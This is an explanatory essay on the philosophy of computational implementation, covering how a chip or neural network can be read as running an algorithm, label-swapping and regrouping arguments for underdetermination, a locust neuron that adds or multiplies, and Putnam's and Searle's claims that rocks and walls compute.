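# Which algorithm is this hardware running? Reading computation from internal structure, and whether the answer is unique

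## What does it mean for hardware to run an algorithm?

A computer chip is a physical object in which voltages rise and fall and charge moves from place to place. An algorithm is an abstract procedure with steps and intermediate results, such as the school method of adding two numbers column by column and carrying the one. To claim that a chip runs an algorithm is to claim that its physical states correspond, in some orderly way, to the states of the procedure. Philosophers call the task of specifying this correspondence the problem of computational implementation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* surveys several competing answers.

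The problem seldom comes up for a chip with published blueprints, because the designers chose the correspondence and built the hardware to match it. Engineers who open an unknown chip lack that correspondence, so they can trace its wires without knowing what any wire is for. Similarly, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained neural networks by their internal workings, can see every number inside a network but have no record of what the numbers stand for. Both groups have to find a correspondence, and more than one might fit. Two people could then attribute different algorithms to the same device, and both descriptions could pass every test they had agreed on.

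### One logic gate

A voltage can take any value in a range, while a binary digit (a bit) is either 0 or 1, so an engineer has to decide which voltages count as which bit. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a set of undergraduate lecture notes, uses two thresholds because a single one is unworkable. Deciding which side of it a nearby voltage falls on takes slow and expensive measurement. With two thresholds, voltages at or below the lower one are 0, and voltages at or above the upper one are 1. The band between them is a "forbidden zone", where a device may treat a voltage as either bit or as neither, and needn't be consistent.

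Noise is the reason for discarding so much of the detail in a voltage. Suppose a continuous voltage represents the brightness of a point in a picture, and the signal passes through a chain of blocks that copy or invert it. Each block adds a small error. A slightly wrong voltage looks the same as a correct voltage for a slightly different picture, so later blocks can't repair it and the errors accumulate. With two thresholds, and with outputs held to tighter limits than inputs, each block can absorb the small errors of the block before it.

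Texas Instruments' *SNx4HC04 Hex Inverters* (1982) is the datasheet for a chip that holds six copies of about the simplest gate. On a 4.5-volt supply, an input up to 1.35 V counts as low and an input of at least 3.15 V counts as high. A low input drives the output to at least 4.4 V under a light load, and a high input drives it to 0.1 V or less. The change takes up to 19 billionths of a second at 25 °C. The function table has two rows, L to H and H to L, where L and H are voltage levels, not bits. The rows become the logical operation NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, once someone specifies that high means 1 and low means 0, a convention engineers call positive logic.

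A truth table lists the output for every combination of input bits. A table for *n* inputs has 2^n rows, so three inputs need eight. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of them is. If every gate in a circuit has a truth table and the wiring contains no loops, the whole circuit has a truth table too, and anyone can work it out by following the values through gate by gate.

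An *encoding* is the rule for which physical states stand for which values. In the inverter, each wire carries one bit by itself. But two wires can also carry a bit together, for example if the bit is 0 when their voltages agree and 1 when they differ. Someone who looks at only one of the wires may then learn nothing about the bit. This is a *distributed encoding*, in which the joint state of several wires, rather than any single wire, carries a value.

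### Function, algorithm and device

One way to add 27 and 15 is to work in columns. Adding 7 and 5 gives 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. Adding 2, 1 and the carried 1 gives 4, so the answer is 42. Another way is to start at 27 and count up fifteen times. Both methods give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers, so they compute the same *function*, meaning the same pairing of inputs with outputs. They are different *algorithms* because their intermediate steps and variables differ. Column addition uses a carried digit, whereas counting uses a running total and the number of steps left.

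Hardware offers the same choice. Imagine two chips that each add a pair of two-bit numbers. The first works in columns. In the rightmost column, an XOR gate produces the sum digit and an AND gate produces the carry. Shagrir (2022) borrows this two-gate adder from the philosopher Ned Block in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. More gates then add the carry into the next column. The second chip is a memory that stores sixteen answers, and the four input bits select one of them. Both chips have the same sixteen-row truth table, but only the first has a wire for the carry.

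Machines built from quite different materials can also execute the same algorithm. The vision scientist David Marr popularized a layered picture of this. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, distinguished the nature of a computation, the algorithms for it, the mechanisms that an algorithm commits to, and the hardware. He called these levels "nearly independent" because the available hardware limits the choice of mechanisms. Marr later used the example of a cash register, which University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describes at three levels: the arithmetic laws that make up the theory of addition, the procedure of adding the least significant digits first and carrying, and "wires and transistors".

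### The mapping condition

There are two routes from the present state of a device to a statement about where the algorithm will be one step later. On the first route, an observer translates the physical state into a state of the algorithm and then carries out one step of the algorithm on paper. On the second, the observer lets the physics run for as long as a step takes and translates whatever state the device ends up in. If the device runs the algorithm, both routes give the same result. Write *p* for the physical state, *H*(*p*) for the state that the physics turns it into, *E* for the translation and *A* for one step of the algorithm. The condition is

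*E*(*H*(*p*)) = *A*(*E*(*p*))

for every *p* in the range that the claim covers. An algorithm together with a mapping *E* from the system's physical states to the algorithm's states is a *reading* of the system, and this equation is the least that a reading has to satisfy.

In the condition for the Texas Instruments inverter at 4.5 V, the encoding applies to the input wire before the step and to the output wire after it.

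| Input voltage | Encoded input | NOT, on paper | Output voltage | Encoded output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 V | 0 | 1 | 4.4 V or more | 1 |
| 3.9 V | 1 | 0 | 0.1 V or less | 0 |
| 2.2 V | no value | no value | no guarantee | no value |

The third and fifth columns match wherever the encoding assigns a value, so reading the gate as NOT with positive logic passes. The 2.2 V row lies in the forbidden zone, which the claim doesn't cover, so it isn't a failure.

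Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, draw the condition as a square with physical states along the bottom and abstract states along the top. In their example of a computer doing addition, the user sets the voltages in two registers to represent 01 and 10, the hardware changes the voltages, and the user translates the final voltages as 11, the same result as adding the numbers on paper. The final translation needn't be the reverse of the first. They mention a form of computing with nuclear magnetic resonance in which the inputs to a gate are the phases and delays of radio pulses, while the output is the strength of a measured signal.

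Real devices are imprecise and nobody can test every state, so Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, require the two routes to agree only to within an error tolerance, over a range of starting states wide enough to give confidence. They add that when the routes disagree, an engineer repairs the device, because the algorithm is the specification, whereas a scientist repairs the model. A person studying an unknown chip or a trained network is in the scientist's position, because they take the object as it is and can revise only *E* and *A*.

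*E* largely groups physical states into classes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system has uncountably many states in ordinary physics but at most countably many in a typical computational description, so whole classes of physical states must share one computational state. The inverter's encoding puts every voltage from 0 to 1.35 V into one class. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines implementation using this kind of grouping. His definition requires that the physical states can be grouped into types that match the formal states one to one, with corresponding transitions. He also requires the formal structure to correspond to the system's *causal* structure, which is a stronger condition than a match between two lists of states. Some philosophers think that without such a requirement, almost any object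 would satisfy the definition for almost any algorithm.

The two adding chips show why the freedom in *E* matters. If an observer applies the condition only to a whole run, from inputs to final answer, the condition tests only which function the chip computes, and both chips pass as adders. To test for column addition, the observer must also apply it at the intermediate steps, so something in the device must represent the carry. The memory chip has no wire for it. But the carry out of the rightmost column is 1 exactly when both of the rightmost input bits are 1, and those bits are on the chip's input wires. An encoding that is allowed to compute the AND of two wires can therefore produce the carry from them, even though the chip itself doesn't compute it. Much of the disagreement about readings is over how much computation an encoding may do.

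### Neural networks in the same terms

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in *layers*. Each layer is a row of *units*, and each unit holds a number called its *activation*. The activations of the first layer are the input, those of the last layer are the output, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. Each connection from a unit to a unit in the next layer has a number called a *weight*. To find a unit's activation, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by the weight on its connection to that unit, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, without a designer deciding what any hidden unit will stand for.

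The mapping condition stays the same when activations replace voltages. *p* is the list of activations in a layer, and *H* is the calculation that produces the next layer's activations. A network is usually a program running on a chip, so voltages encode its activations. We can still ask what algorithm the voltages implement, or treat the activations as the lower level and ask what algorithm *they* implement.

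Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The algorithm takes four bits, *x*1 to *x*4. It sets a variable *B*1 to 1 if *x*1 and *x*2 are equal and to 0 otherwise, sets *B*2 in the same way from *x*3 and *x*4, and outputs 1 if *B*1 and *B*2 are equal. The network has four units in its first hidden layer, whose weights of 1 and −1 give them the activations

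*h*1 = max(0, *x*1 − *x*2), *h*2 = max(0, *x*2 − *x*1), *h*3 = max(0, *x*3 − *x*4), *h*4 = max(0, *x*4 − *x*3).

When *x*1 and *x*2 are equal, *h*1 and *h*2 are both 0. When the inputs differ, one of *h*1 and *h*2 is 1 and the other is 0. So *B*1 is 1 if *h*1 equals *h*2 and 0 if not, and *h*3 and *h*4 encode *B*2 in the same way. Neither unit in a pair is enough alone, since *h*1 is 0 both when the inputs are equal and when *x*1 is 0 and *x*2 is 1.

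For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the hidden activations are 1, 0, 0, 0. These translate to *B*1 = 0 and *B*2 = 1, the same values the algorithm computes. The remaining layers produce zero when *B*1 and *B*2 agree and a positive number when they differ. The encoding translates zero to 1 and positive numbers to 0. Here *B*1 and *B*2 differ, so the network produces a positive number, which translates to the correct output, 0.

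Unlike a chip, a trained network has not been engineered to keep its activations out of a forbidden zone, so the researcher has to choose how to divide them into discrete values or use an algorithm whose variables are continuous. Shagrir argues that a network with continuous activations can still compute, since replacing an all-or-nothing activation function with a smooth one makes the network less digital but no less of a computer. Networks are harder to discretize, but they are easy to inspect and change. A researcher can record or overwrite any activation, and Geiger and colleagues observe that the only limit is the amount of computation the tools require.

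### Four questions about uniqueness

The question of whether a system has one correct algorithm can mean any of four things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

*Is the function fixed?* Measurement shows that the inverter turns low into high and high into low. Describing this behavior in bits requires choosing an encoding. Horsman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a switch whose "up" position could equally well be 0 or 1. The choice makes no difference for the inverter, because NOT remains NOT when the labels are swapped, but this isn't true of every gate.

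Knowing a device's function is not enough to determine its algorithm, as the two adding chips show. If an observer can also see every wire or weight and every state the system passes through, there are two possible outcomes. Either only one algorithm remains, or two or more incompatible readings fit all the evidence and meet all the criteria that the parties accept. The second outcome is called *underdetermination*.

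*Is the location fixed?* Two researchers might agree on the algorithm but disagree about which parts of the system hold its variables. The small network above has a unit in its second hidden layer with activation *h*1 + *h*2. That sum is zero exactly when *x*1 equals *x*2, so an observer can recover *B*1 from this one unit just as well as from the earlier pair. Observing ordinary runs cannot distinguish the two locations, but an *intervention*, forcing part of the system into a chosen state and letting the rest run on, can. Under the algorithm, if we force the later unit to zero on the input 1, 0, 1, 1, as if *x*1 and *x*2 had been equal, the output should flip to 1. The output stays the same because another unit in the same layer still registers the difference between *x*1 and *x*2. Forcing *h*1 and *h*2 to be equal does flip the output.

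Whether anyone can find the algorithm is a separate question from whether the answer is unique. Testing an adder on all 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers would take about 10^22 years at a billion tests a second. Opening the device may be faster, but only if the observer can recognise how it encodes the numbers, and the encoding could be too well hidden for any feasible search to find. There might then be exactly one right answer that nobody will ever find. A researcher may also find one reading in an afternoon when the system has several others, so finding a reading easily is no evidence that it is the only one.

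## Can the same circuit be read as running different algorithms?

A calculator that adds decimal numbers converts each number into a pattern of voltages, combines the patterns, and converts the result back into digits. The keys and display fix the meaning of the input and output but leave open what the voltages in between mean. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2020), in *Swapping ones and zeroes*, used this to attribute two different algorithms to one machine.

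On the ordinary reading of Pruss's example, a voltage of 0.63 V or less is 0 and a voltage of 1.17 V or more is 1. The alternative reading swaps the two labels on every internal wire and leaves the keys and the display alone. On this reading, with eight wires, the machine converts 0 to 11111111, 1 to 11111110, and in general any number *x* to 255 − *x*. Here is 3 + 5 on both readings, with L for a low voltage and H for a high one.

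| | Voltages | High means 1 | Low means 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key pressed: 3 | LLLLLLHH | 00000011 = 3 | 11111100 = 252 |
| Key pressed: 5 | LLLLLHLH | 00000101 = 5 | 11111010 = 250 |
| Result on the wires | LLLLHLLL | 00001000 = 8 | 11110111 = 247 |
| Display | | 8 | 255 − 247 = 8 |

On the alternative reading, the middle step takes 252 and 250 to 247, so it isn't addition. Pruss calls it "inv-add". Let *a* and *b* be the relabelled inputs. The ordinary values on the wires are then 255 − *a* and 255 − *b*. The circuit adds these, and relabelling the sum means subtracting it from 255, which gives *a* + *b* − 255. Values on eight wires wrap around to 0 after 255, so subtracting 255 is the same as adding 1, and the operation is *a* + *b* + 1 modulo 256. For 252 and 250, the sum is 252 + 250 + 1 = 503, and 503 − 256 = 247.

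### How AND becomes OR

The extra 1 comes from the gates. In *The indeterminacy of computation* (2021), Fresco, Copeland and Wolf describe a gate that outputs between 1.0 and 1.5 V when both inputs are in that range, and between 0.2 and 0.7 V when either input is in the lower range. They note that the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz had essentially the same example in about 1950.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High means 1 | Low means 1 |
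| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The fourth column is the truth table of AND, and the fifth is that of OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Two functions are *duals* when swapping every 0 and 1 in the truth table of one gives the truth table of the other. NAND and NOR (AND and OR with the output flipped) are duals, and so are XOR and XNOR, the gate that outputs 1 when its inputs are equal. NOT is its own dual, or *self-dual*.

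With the labels swapped, the XOR and AND gates in the adder's rightmost column become XNOR for the sum digit and OR for the carry. Two 0s give a sum digit of 1 and no carry, and two 1s give a sum digit of 1 and a carry of 1, which is binary 11, or 3. So the column adds its two bits and then adds 1.

Each of the other seven columns takes three bits (two digits and a carry). The sum digit is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and the carry is 1 if at least two are. Both rules stay the same after the swap, even though the ANDs that implement them become ORs and the ORs become ANDs. The difference between adding and inv-adding therefore comes entirely from the one remaining column.

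Inv-adding is arguably just adding in a different notation, since the wiring diagram is the same on both readings and a simple dictionary translates between them. However, an algorithm is supposed to be distinguished from others by its intermediate steps, and the two readings assign different intermediate values. While the machine adds 3 and 5, the carry out of the rightmost column is 1 on the ordinary reading and 0 on the other. Pruss says that in practice we settle the matter by asking what the programmers intended, and then imagines an eccentric engineer who builds a calculator without ever deciding which way to read the voltages.

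We also don't have to swap all the labels together. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, takes a device with two two-position inputs and a two-position pointer and labels each of the three separately. The eight possible labelings give eight different logic gates, four of them versions of AND and four versions of OR, with various inputs and outputs negated. Inside a larger circuit, the only constraint is that a wire must have the same labels at both ends. A circuit with *m* internal wires therefore has 2^*m* such readings, all with the same meanings at the keys and the display. In some of them, an inverter passes its bit along unchanged, because high means 1 on its input and low means 1 on its output.

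Stoica argues that the construction of a device doesn't show what it really computes. Two push buttons in series with a light bulb look like an AND gate, because the bulb lights only if someone presses both. But the variables could just as well stand for "the button is off" and "the bulb is off". The bulb is off if either button is off, so under this reading the circuit computes OR.

### One gate with three voltage ranges

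Swapping labels only renames the two classes of voltage. An observer can also move the boundary between them. Shagrir (2001), in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, imagines a gate that responds differently to three voltage ranges: low (0 to 2.5 V), middle (2.5 to 5 V) and high (5 to 10 V). Two high inputs produce a high output, two low inputs produce a low output, and every other combination produces a middle output.

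| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Only high means 1 | Middle and high mean 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle | low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
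| high | middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

An observer who groups the middle voltage range with the low one reads the circuit as an AND gate, while an observer who groups it with the high one reads it as an OR gate. Both read high voltages as 1 and low voltages as 0, so they disagree only about the middle range. The first observer treats the difference between 1 V and 4 V as noise, while the second treats it as the difference between 0 and 1.

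Regrouping can also produce changes that swapping labels can't. Shagrir's full device has a second three-range gate, which gives a high output when exactly one input is high, a low output when both are low, and a middle output otherwise. If only high means 1, this gate computes XOR, and the two gates together add a pair of one-bit numbers. If middle and high both mean 1, both gates compute OR instead, so the device is no longer an adder. Swapping the labels couldn't turn XOR into OR, because the two aren't duals.

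Shagrir considers the objection that the gate really computes a three-valued function, shown in the first three columns of the table, and that AND and OR are just less detailed descriptions of it. I think the objection is right about this gate as a physical object. From the three-valued description, we can predict everything that we can predict from either binary description. We can also predict whether an output will be low or middle, which we can't do from the AND description. AND and OR are then compatible, because both are partial descriptions of the same function.

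Shagrir has two replies. First, we classify a device's computation by the structure that underlies the task at hand. If two devices both add, we count them as equivalent for that purpose, even if one also has a third range that nobody uses. Second, he changes the example. Suppose the voltages have only two ranges and follow one logical pattern, while the temperatures of the same gates follow another. There may then be no deeper function from which both patterns derive. As Shagrir points out, he is claiming only that some devices implement more than one structure, which is much weaker than claiming that every device implements every structure.

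### Recoding several wires at once

So far each bit has stayed on its own wire. A distributed encoding removes that restriction, and the number of possible readings then explodes.

A bundle of *n* wires with two states each has 2^*n* joint states. A *recoding* is a one-to-one relabeling of these joint states, so there are (2^*n*)! recodings. If each wire must still carry one bit, we can choose only which wire carries which bit, in *n*! ways, and whether to swap the two labels on each wire, in 2^*n* ways.

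| Wires | Joint states | All recodings | Recodings with one bit per wire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | 48 |
| 8 | 256 | 256!, a number with 507 digits | 10,321,920 |

Pruss's swap is one of the ten million or so in the last cell. With two wires, each of the remaining 16 recodings makes at least one bit depend on whether the two wires agree. With three wires, comparisons like this are enough for only 1,344 of the 40,320 recodings (including the 48), and the rest need something more complicated, such as a bit that depends on the AND of two wires. Some recodings across many wires are ordinary. Computers negate a number by flipping every bit and adding 1, and Stoica gives this as a reinterpretation that isn't simply bit flipping. The added 1 can carry along the whole row, so the new value of one bit can depend on several of the old ones.

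Every one of these recodings passes the mapping condition. Suppose the first part of a circuit turns the input *x* into a joint state *F*(*x*) of the bundle, and the second part turns that state into the output *G*(*F*(*x*)). Take any recoding *R*, and write *R*⁻¹ for the recoding that undoes it. Then

*G*(*F*(*x*)) = *G*(*R*⁻¹(*R*(*F*(*x*)))).

The new algorithm does *F* followed by *R* as its first step, and *R*⁻¹ followed by *G* as its second. Its variables have the values that the recoding assigns to the wires, and it gives the same answers as the circuit for every input. Most of the new algorithms would take very long to write down, since a typical rearrangement of 256 items has no description much shorter than the full list. The condition doesn't limit the length of the description, so anyone who wants to exclude these algorithms needs a further rule. Philosophers have proposed several.

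### Which change counts as a change to one variable?

Geiger and colleagues give an example of a two-wire recoding that changes more than the names of the gates. They apply it to the same four-bit comparison algorithm as in their small neural network example, where *B*1 and *B*2 again record whether each pair of inputs is equal.

Another circuit has two wires in the middle, carrying bits *d*1 and *d*2. An XNOR gate sets *d*1 to 1 if *x*1 and *x*2 are equal. A four-input gate takes all the inputs directly and sets *d*2 to 1 if an even number of them are 1. The output copies *d*2. If we read the circuit wire by wire, it checks whether the number of 1s in the input is even, and *d*1 doesn't affect the output.

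The recoding replaces (*d*1, *d*2) with two new bits, *B*1 = *d*1 and *B*2 = XNOR(*d*1, *d*2), so *B*2 is 1 when the two wires agree.

| *d*1 | *d*2 | *B*1 | *B*2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row the output is 1 exactly when *B*1 equals *B*2. *B*2 is the comparison of *x*3 with *x*4, because *d*2 is the result of comparing the first comparison with the second, and comparing *d*2 with *d*1 cancels the first and leaves the second. So the same wires also carry the variables of the comparison algorithm.

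The two readings have different causal arrows. On the wire-by-wire reading, all four inputs point to *d*2, *d*2 points to the output, and *d*1 points to nothing. On the comparison reading, *x*1 and *x*2 point to *B*1, *x*3 and *x*4 point to *B*2, and *B*1 and *B*2 both point to the output. So we can't say here, as one could with the inverted adder, that the diagram is the same and only the labels have moved.

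An intervention could distinguish between two proposed locations for a variable in the small network. To see whether one could also decide between these readings, suppose we flip some of the middle wires after they have settled.

| What we do to the wires | Wire-by-wire reading | Comparison reading | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip the first | changes *d*1 | changes *B*1 and *B*2 | stays the same |
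| Flip the second | changes *d*2 | changes *B*2 | flips |
| Flip both | changes *d*1 and *d*2 | changes *B*1 | flips |

Both readings predict the right output every time. When we flip only the first wire, the output stays the same. In the wire-by-wire reading, this is because *d*1 doesn't matter, while in the comparison reading it is because two changes cancelled out. An operation that changes one variable under one reading can change two under the other, and the output doesn't show how many variables changed.

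There is still an asymmetry, because an engineer with a probe can hold *d*1 at a value, but holding *B*1 at a value means rebuilding part of the circuit. Setting *B*1, unlike flipping it, requires knowing the inputs. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, both middle wires are at 0, and setting *B*1 to 1 without changing *B*2 means putting both at 1. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, the wires are at 0 and 1, and the same change means putting them at 1 and 0. No fixed pair of voltages works for both inputs. To hold *B*1 at 0 for all inputs, we have to fix *d*1 at 0 and replace the four-input gate with one that computes the XOR of *x*3 and *x*4. (The recipe Geiger and colleagues print for this case fixes *d*1 at 1 and uses an XNOR gate, which holds *B*1 at 1.)

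If only simple physical operations count as interventions, we should prefer the wire-by-wire reading. Geiger and colleagues don't apply that limit to implementation itself. They are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the comparison algorithm in a minimal sense, and they attribute the feeling that it doesn't *really* do so to our standards for a good explanation.

The asymmetry also depends on how the circuit is wired. Suppose the circuit computes *d*2 in stages from two-input XNOR gates: it compares *d*1 with *x*3, and then compares the result with *x*4. For every input, *d*2 has the same value as before, but *d*1 now feeds into it. If we flip *d*1 and let the rest of the circuit run, *d*2 flips too. Whether the two wires agree stays the same, so *B*1 changes and *B*2 doesn't, and forcing a single wire is a clean intervention on *B*1. Two circuits can therefore have the same values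 on the same pair of wires but differ in how easily they fit the comparison reading, and an observer has to see the connections to tell.

### Grouping states and interpreting them

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, separate an observer's choice of how to group physical states from the choice of which values to assign to the groups. *Functional indeterminacy* arises when there is more than one acceptable grouping. *Interpretative indeterminacy* arises when the grouping is settled but there is more than one acceptable assignment of values.

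Shagrir's three-range gate is a case of functional indeterminacy, and the AND gate that becomes an OR gate is a case of interpretative indeterminacy. A system can have both kinds, one, or neither. The inverted adder is also an interpretative case, except that Pruss reinterprets only the inside. The two-wire recoding looks to me like a regrouping. It keeps all four joint states distinct, but *d*2 = 1 covers the states 01 and 11, whereas *B*2 = 1 covers 00 and 11.

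Continuous systems can also be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a device produces an output voltage equal to the sum of its input voltages. If each voltage stands for its own size, the device adds. If a voltage of *x* stands for the number 2^*x*, the same device multiplies. Inputs of 2 and 3 still give an output of 5, but these voltages now stand for 4, 8 and 32, and 4 times 8 is 32. Papayannopoulos and colleagues point out that slide rules depend on this. The user adds two lengths, and the rule's logarithmic scale makes the result a product.

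Both kinds of freedom need limits. According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, unrestricted grouping leads to the claim that every physical system implements every formal structure. Unrestricted interpretation allows "deviant" encodings, under which a very simple machine counts as solving very hard or even uncomputable problems, because the problem is actually solved in the encoding.

Philosophers disagree about whether the interpretative kind shows anything about computation. In an example from Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a single gate connects two touch sensors to a mechanical arm. In one arrangement, a touched sensor sends a high voltage and a high output moves the arm. The arm then moves if either sensor is touched, and OR explains the movement. In the other arrangement, a touched sensor sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm. The arm then moves only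 if both sensors are touched, and AND explains the movement. Shagrir concludes that something outside the gate determines which function it computes, and proposes that the deciding factor is what the voltages represent.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, the philosopher Frances Egan answers that ordinary causal facts are enough. Once someone has specified how the gate behaves under each voltage and how it connects to the sensors and the arm, Egan sees no indeterminacy left for represented content to resolve. This is a good answer for the arm, because those connections fix how to label the gate's inputs and outputs. It doesn't extend to the inverted adder, whose keys and display fix the labels for inputs and outputs but not for the steps in between.

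In *The Determinacy of Computation*, Curtis-Trudel (2022) accepts that a system can implement several computations at once, but only relative to different labelling schemes. Relative to any one scheme, it has a unique computational identity. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) reserve "indeterminacy" for the stronger case in which there is "no fact of the matter" about which of several functions a system is computing. The two papers agree about what the voltages do, but differ over whether the question of which function a system computes has an answer when no labelling scheme is specified.

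### A neuron that adds or multiplies

Brains don't come with a designer's labels, so Fresco and colleagues ask what this means for neuroscience. Their main example is a neuron in the locust's visual system that responds to objects on a collision course and typically triggers escape. It receives an excitatory signal related to how fast the object's image is growing and an inhibitory signal related to the image's size.

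The neuroscientist Fabrizio Gabbiani and various collaborators spent more than twenty years on what this neuron does with the two signals. Adding them couldn't reproduce the recorded firing rates, and multiplying them could. The proposed mechanism resembles a slide rule. Branches of the neuron compress the incoming signals, roughly as a logarithm would, the signals sum where the branches merge, and the zone that generates the neuron's spikes approximately exponentiates the total. (The compression is clearest for the excitatory signal; the inhibitory one goes through a different, S-shaped transformation.)

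Experiments favoured one hypothesis over its rival for the neuron as a whole. But Fresco and colleagues argue that recordings from the place where the branches merge can't show whether it adds or multiplies. Its physical behaviour fits addition if each input represents its own size, and fits multiplication equally well if each input represents the number whose logarithm is that size. In their phrase, the surrounding parts "tap off" multiplication, and different surroundings could tap off addition from the same tissue.

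They conclude that when a neuroscientist finds a structure that behaves as if it computes a function *f*, the neuroscientist must do more before using *f* to explain the animal's behavior. They must either show that *f* has no equally good rival or find structures before and after this one that use *f* in particular. The paper also speculates that brains may exploit the ambiguity by using one structure for several purposes, but offers no evidence for this.

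Fresco and colleagues think that neither size nor noise would remove the problem in a real brain. Self-dual functions are immune to a swap of labels, but they make up only 1 in 2^(2^(*n*−1)) of the logical functions of *n* inputs, which is a quarter for two inputs and one in 65,536 for five. This figure treats every function as equally likely, whereas evolution and engineering favour some functions over others. An adder's three-input columns, for instance, are self-dual and very common in computers. Fresco and colleagues argue that noise makes the problem worse. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they note that the physical facts don't settle whether a change in temperature is an input to a system or interference with it. The designer of an artefact could say which it is, but a brain has no designer.

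Fresco and colleagues acknowledge that appealing to the surroundings also has a limit. If the surrounding structures also compute, the same ambiguity may arise about what they compute. It doesn't always arise, because the surroundings might not be computational or the whole system might be self-dual. Where it does, researchers may be able to establish only a conditional result, that this part multiplies if those parts take logarithms and exponentials.

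## Does every physical system run every algorithm?

The recodings so far all began with a circuit or a nerve cell that plausibly computes something. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, even a rock, runs every *finite automaton*. An open system here is any object that its surroundings can affect, and a finite automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state from the present one.

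### Labeling the states of a rock

Suppose a traffic-light controller cycles through three states, from red to green to yellow and back to red. Under Putnam's method, a rock implements this controller between 12:00 and 12:07. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) quotes the method at length.

The method assumes that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because signals from natural clocks keep reaching it as radiation and gravity. We can therefore cut its history into seven one-minute stretches that have no states in common. Let *s*1 be the set of states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*2 the set for the second minute, and so on. Then we write the controller's states next to these sets in order.

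| Minute starting | States of the rock | State of the controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 | *s*1 | red |
| 12:01 | *s*2 | green |
| 12:02 | *s*3 | yellow |
| 12:03 | *s*4 | red |
| 12:04 | *s*5 | green |
| 12:05 | *s*6 | yellow |
| 12:06 | *s*7 | red |

The last step is to turn the table into an encoding. "Red" covers any state in *s*1, *s*4 or *s*7, "green" covers *s*2 and *s*5, and "yellow" covers *s*3 and *s*6. If one step is a minute, the rock always moves from red to green, green to yellow and yellow to red. So the mapping condition holds for every state the rock passed through.

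The same construction works for objects other than traffic lights, and a different list of labels would give a different automaton. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (Hemmo and Shenker, 2022) gives an example with eight successive states of one object. Labeling the states alternately 1 and 0 gives 10101010, while labeling the first four 1 and the last four 0 gives 11110000.

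Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural groupings that could rule out a label like "red", so he doesn't rely on the obvious complaint that it covers three stretches of the rock's history with nothing in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland objects instead to the order of Putnam's steps. In a genuine case, someone fixes the encoding first and then uses the computation to work out what the system will do. Putnam starts with the finished computation and divides the rock's history to match it. To extend the table to 12:14, we would have to wait and label seven more minutes of that history, so we can't use the reading to predict anything.

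Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) makes a similar claim in much less detail. Searle says the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecular movement in it has the same formal structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. Before either argument appeared, philosophers in the early 1980s were discussing Ian Hinckfuss's suggestion that the microscopic activity in a pail of water might, by chance, briefly run a human program.

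Searle's second claim doesn't depend on the wall. We define a carburetor by the physical effect it produces, which limits what it can be made of, but we define a computer by an assignment of 0s and 1s. Searle thinks this assignment always comes from an observer. In his words, "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". He concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the wall example, but says it wouldn't help with this deeper problem.

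### States and inputs that never occurred

A calculator that always displays 42 gives the right answer to 27 + 15, but we wouldn't call it an adder, because it would get almost every other sum wrong. Chalmers objects to Putnam's rock argument on the same grounds. A reading has to hold for what the system *would* do in other states and with other inputs, as well as for what it actually did. Philosophers call this a *counterfactual* requirement.

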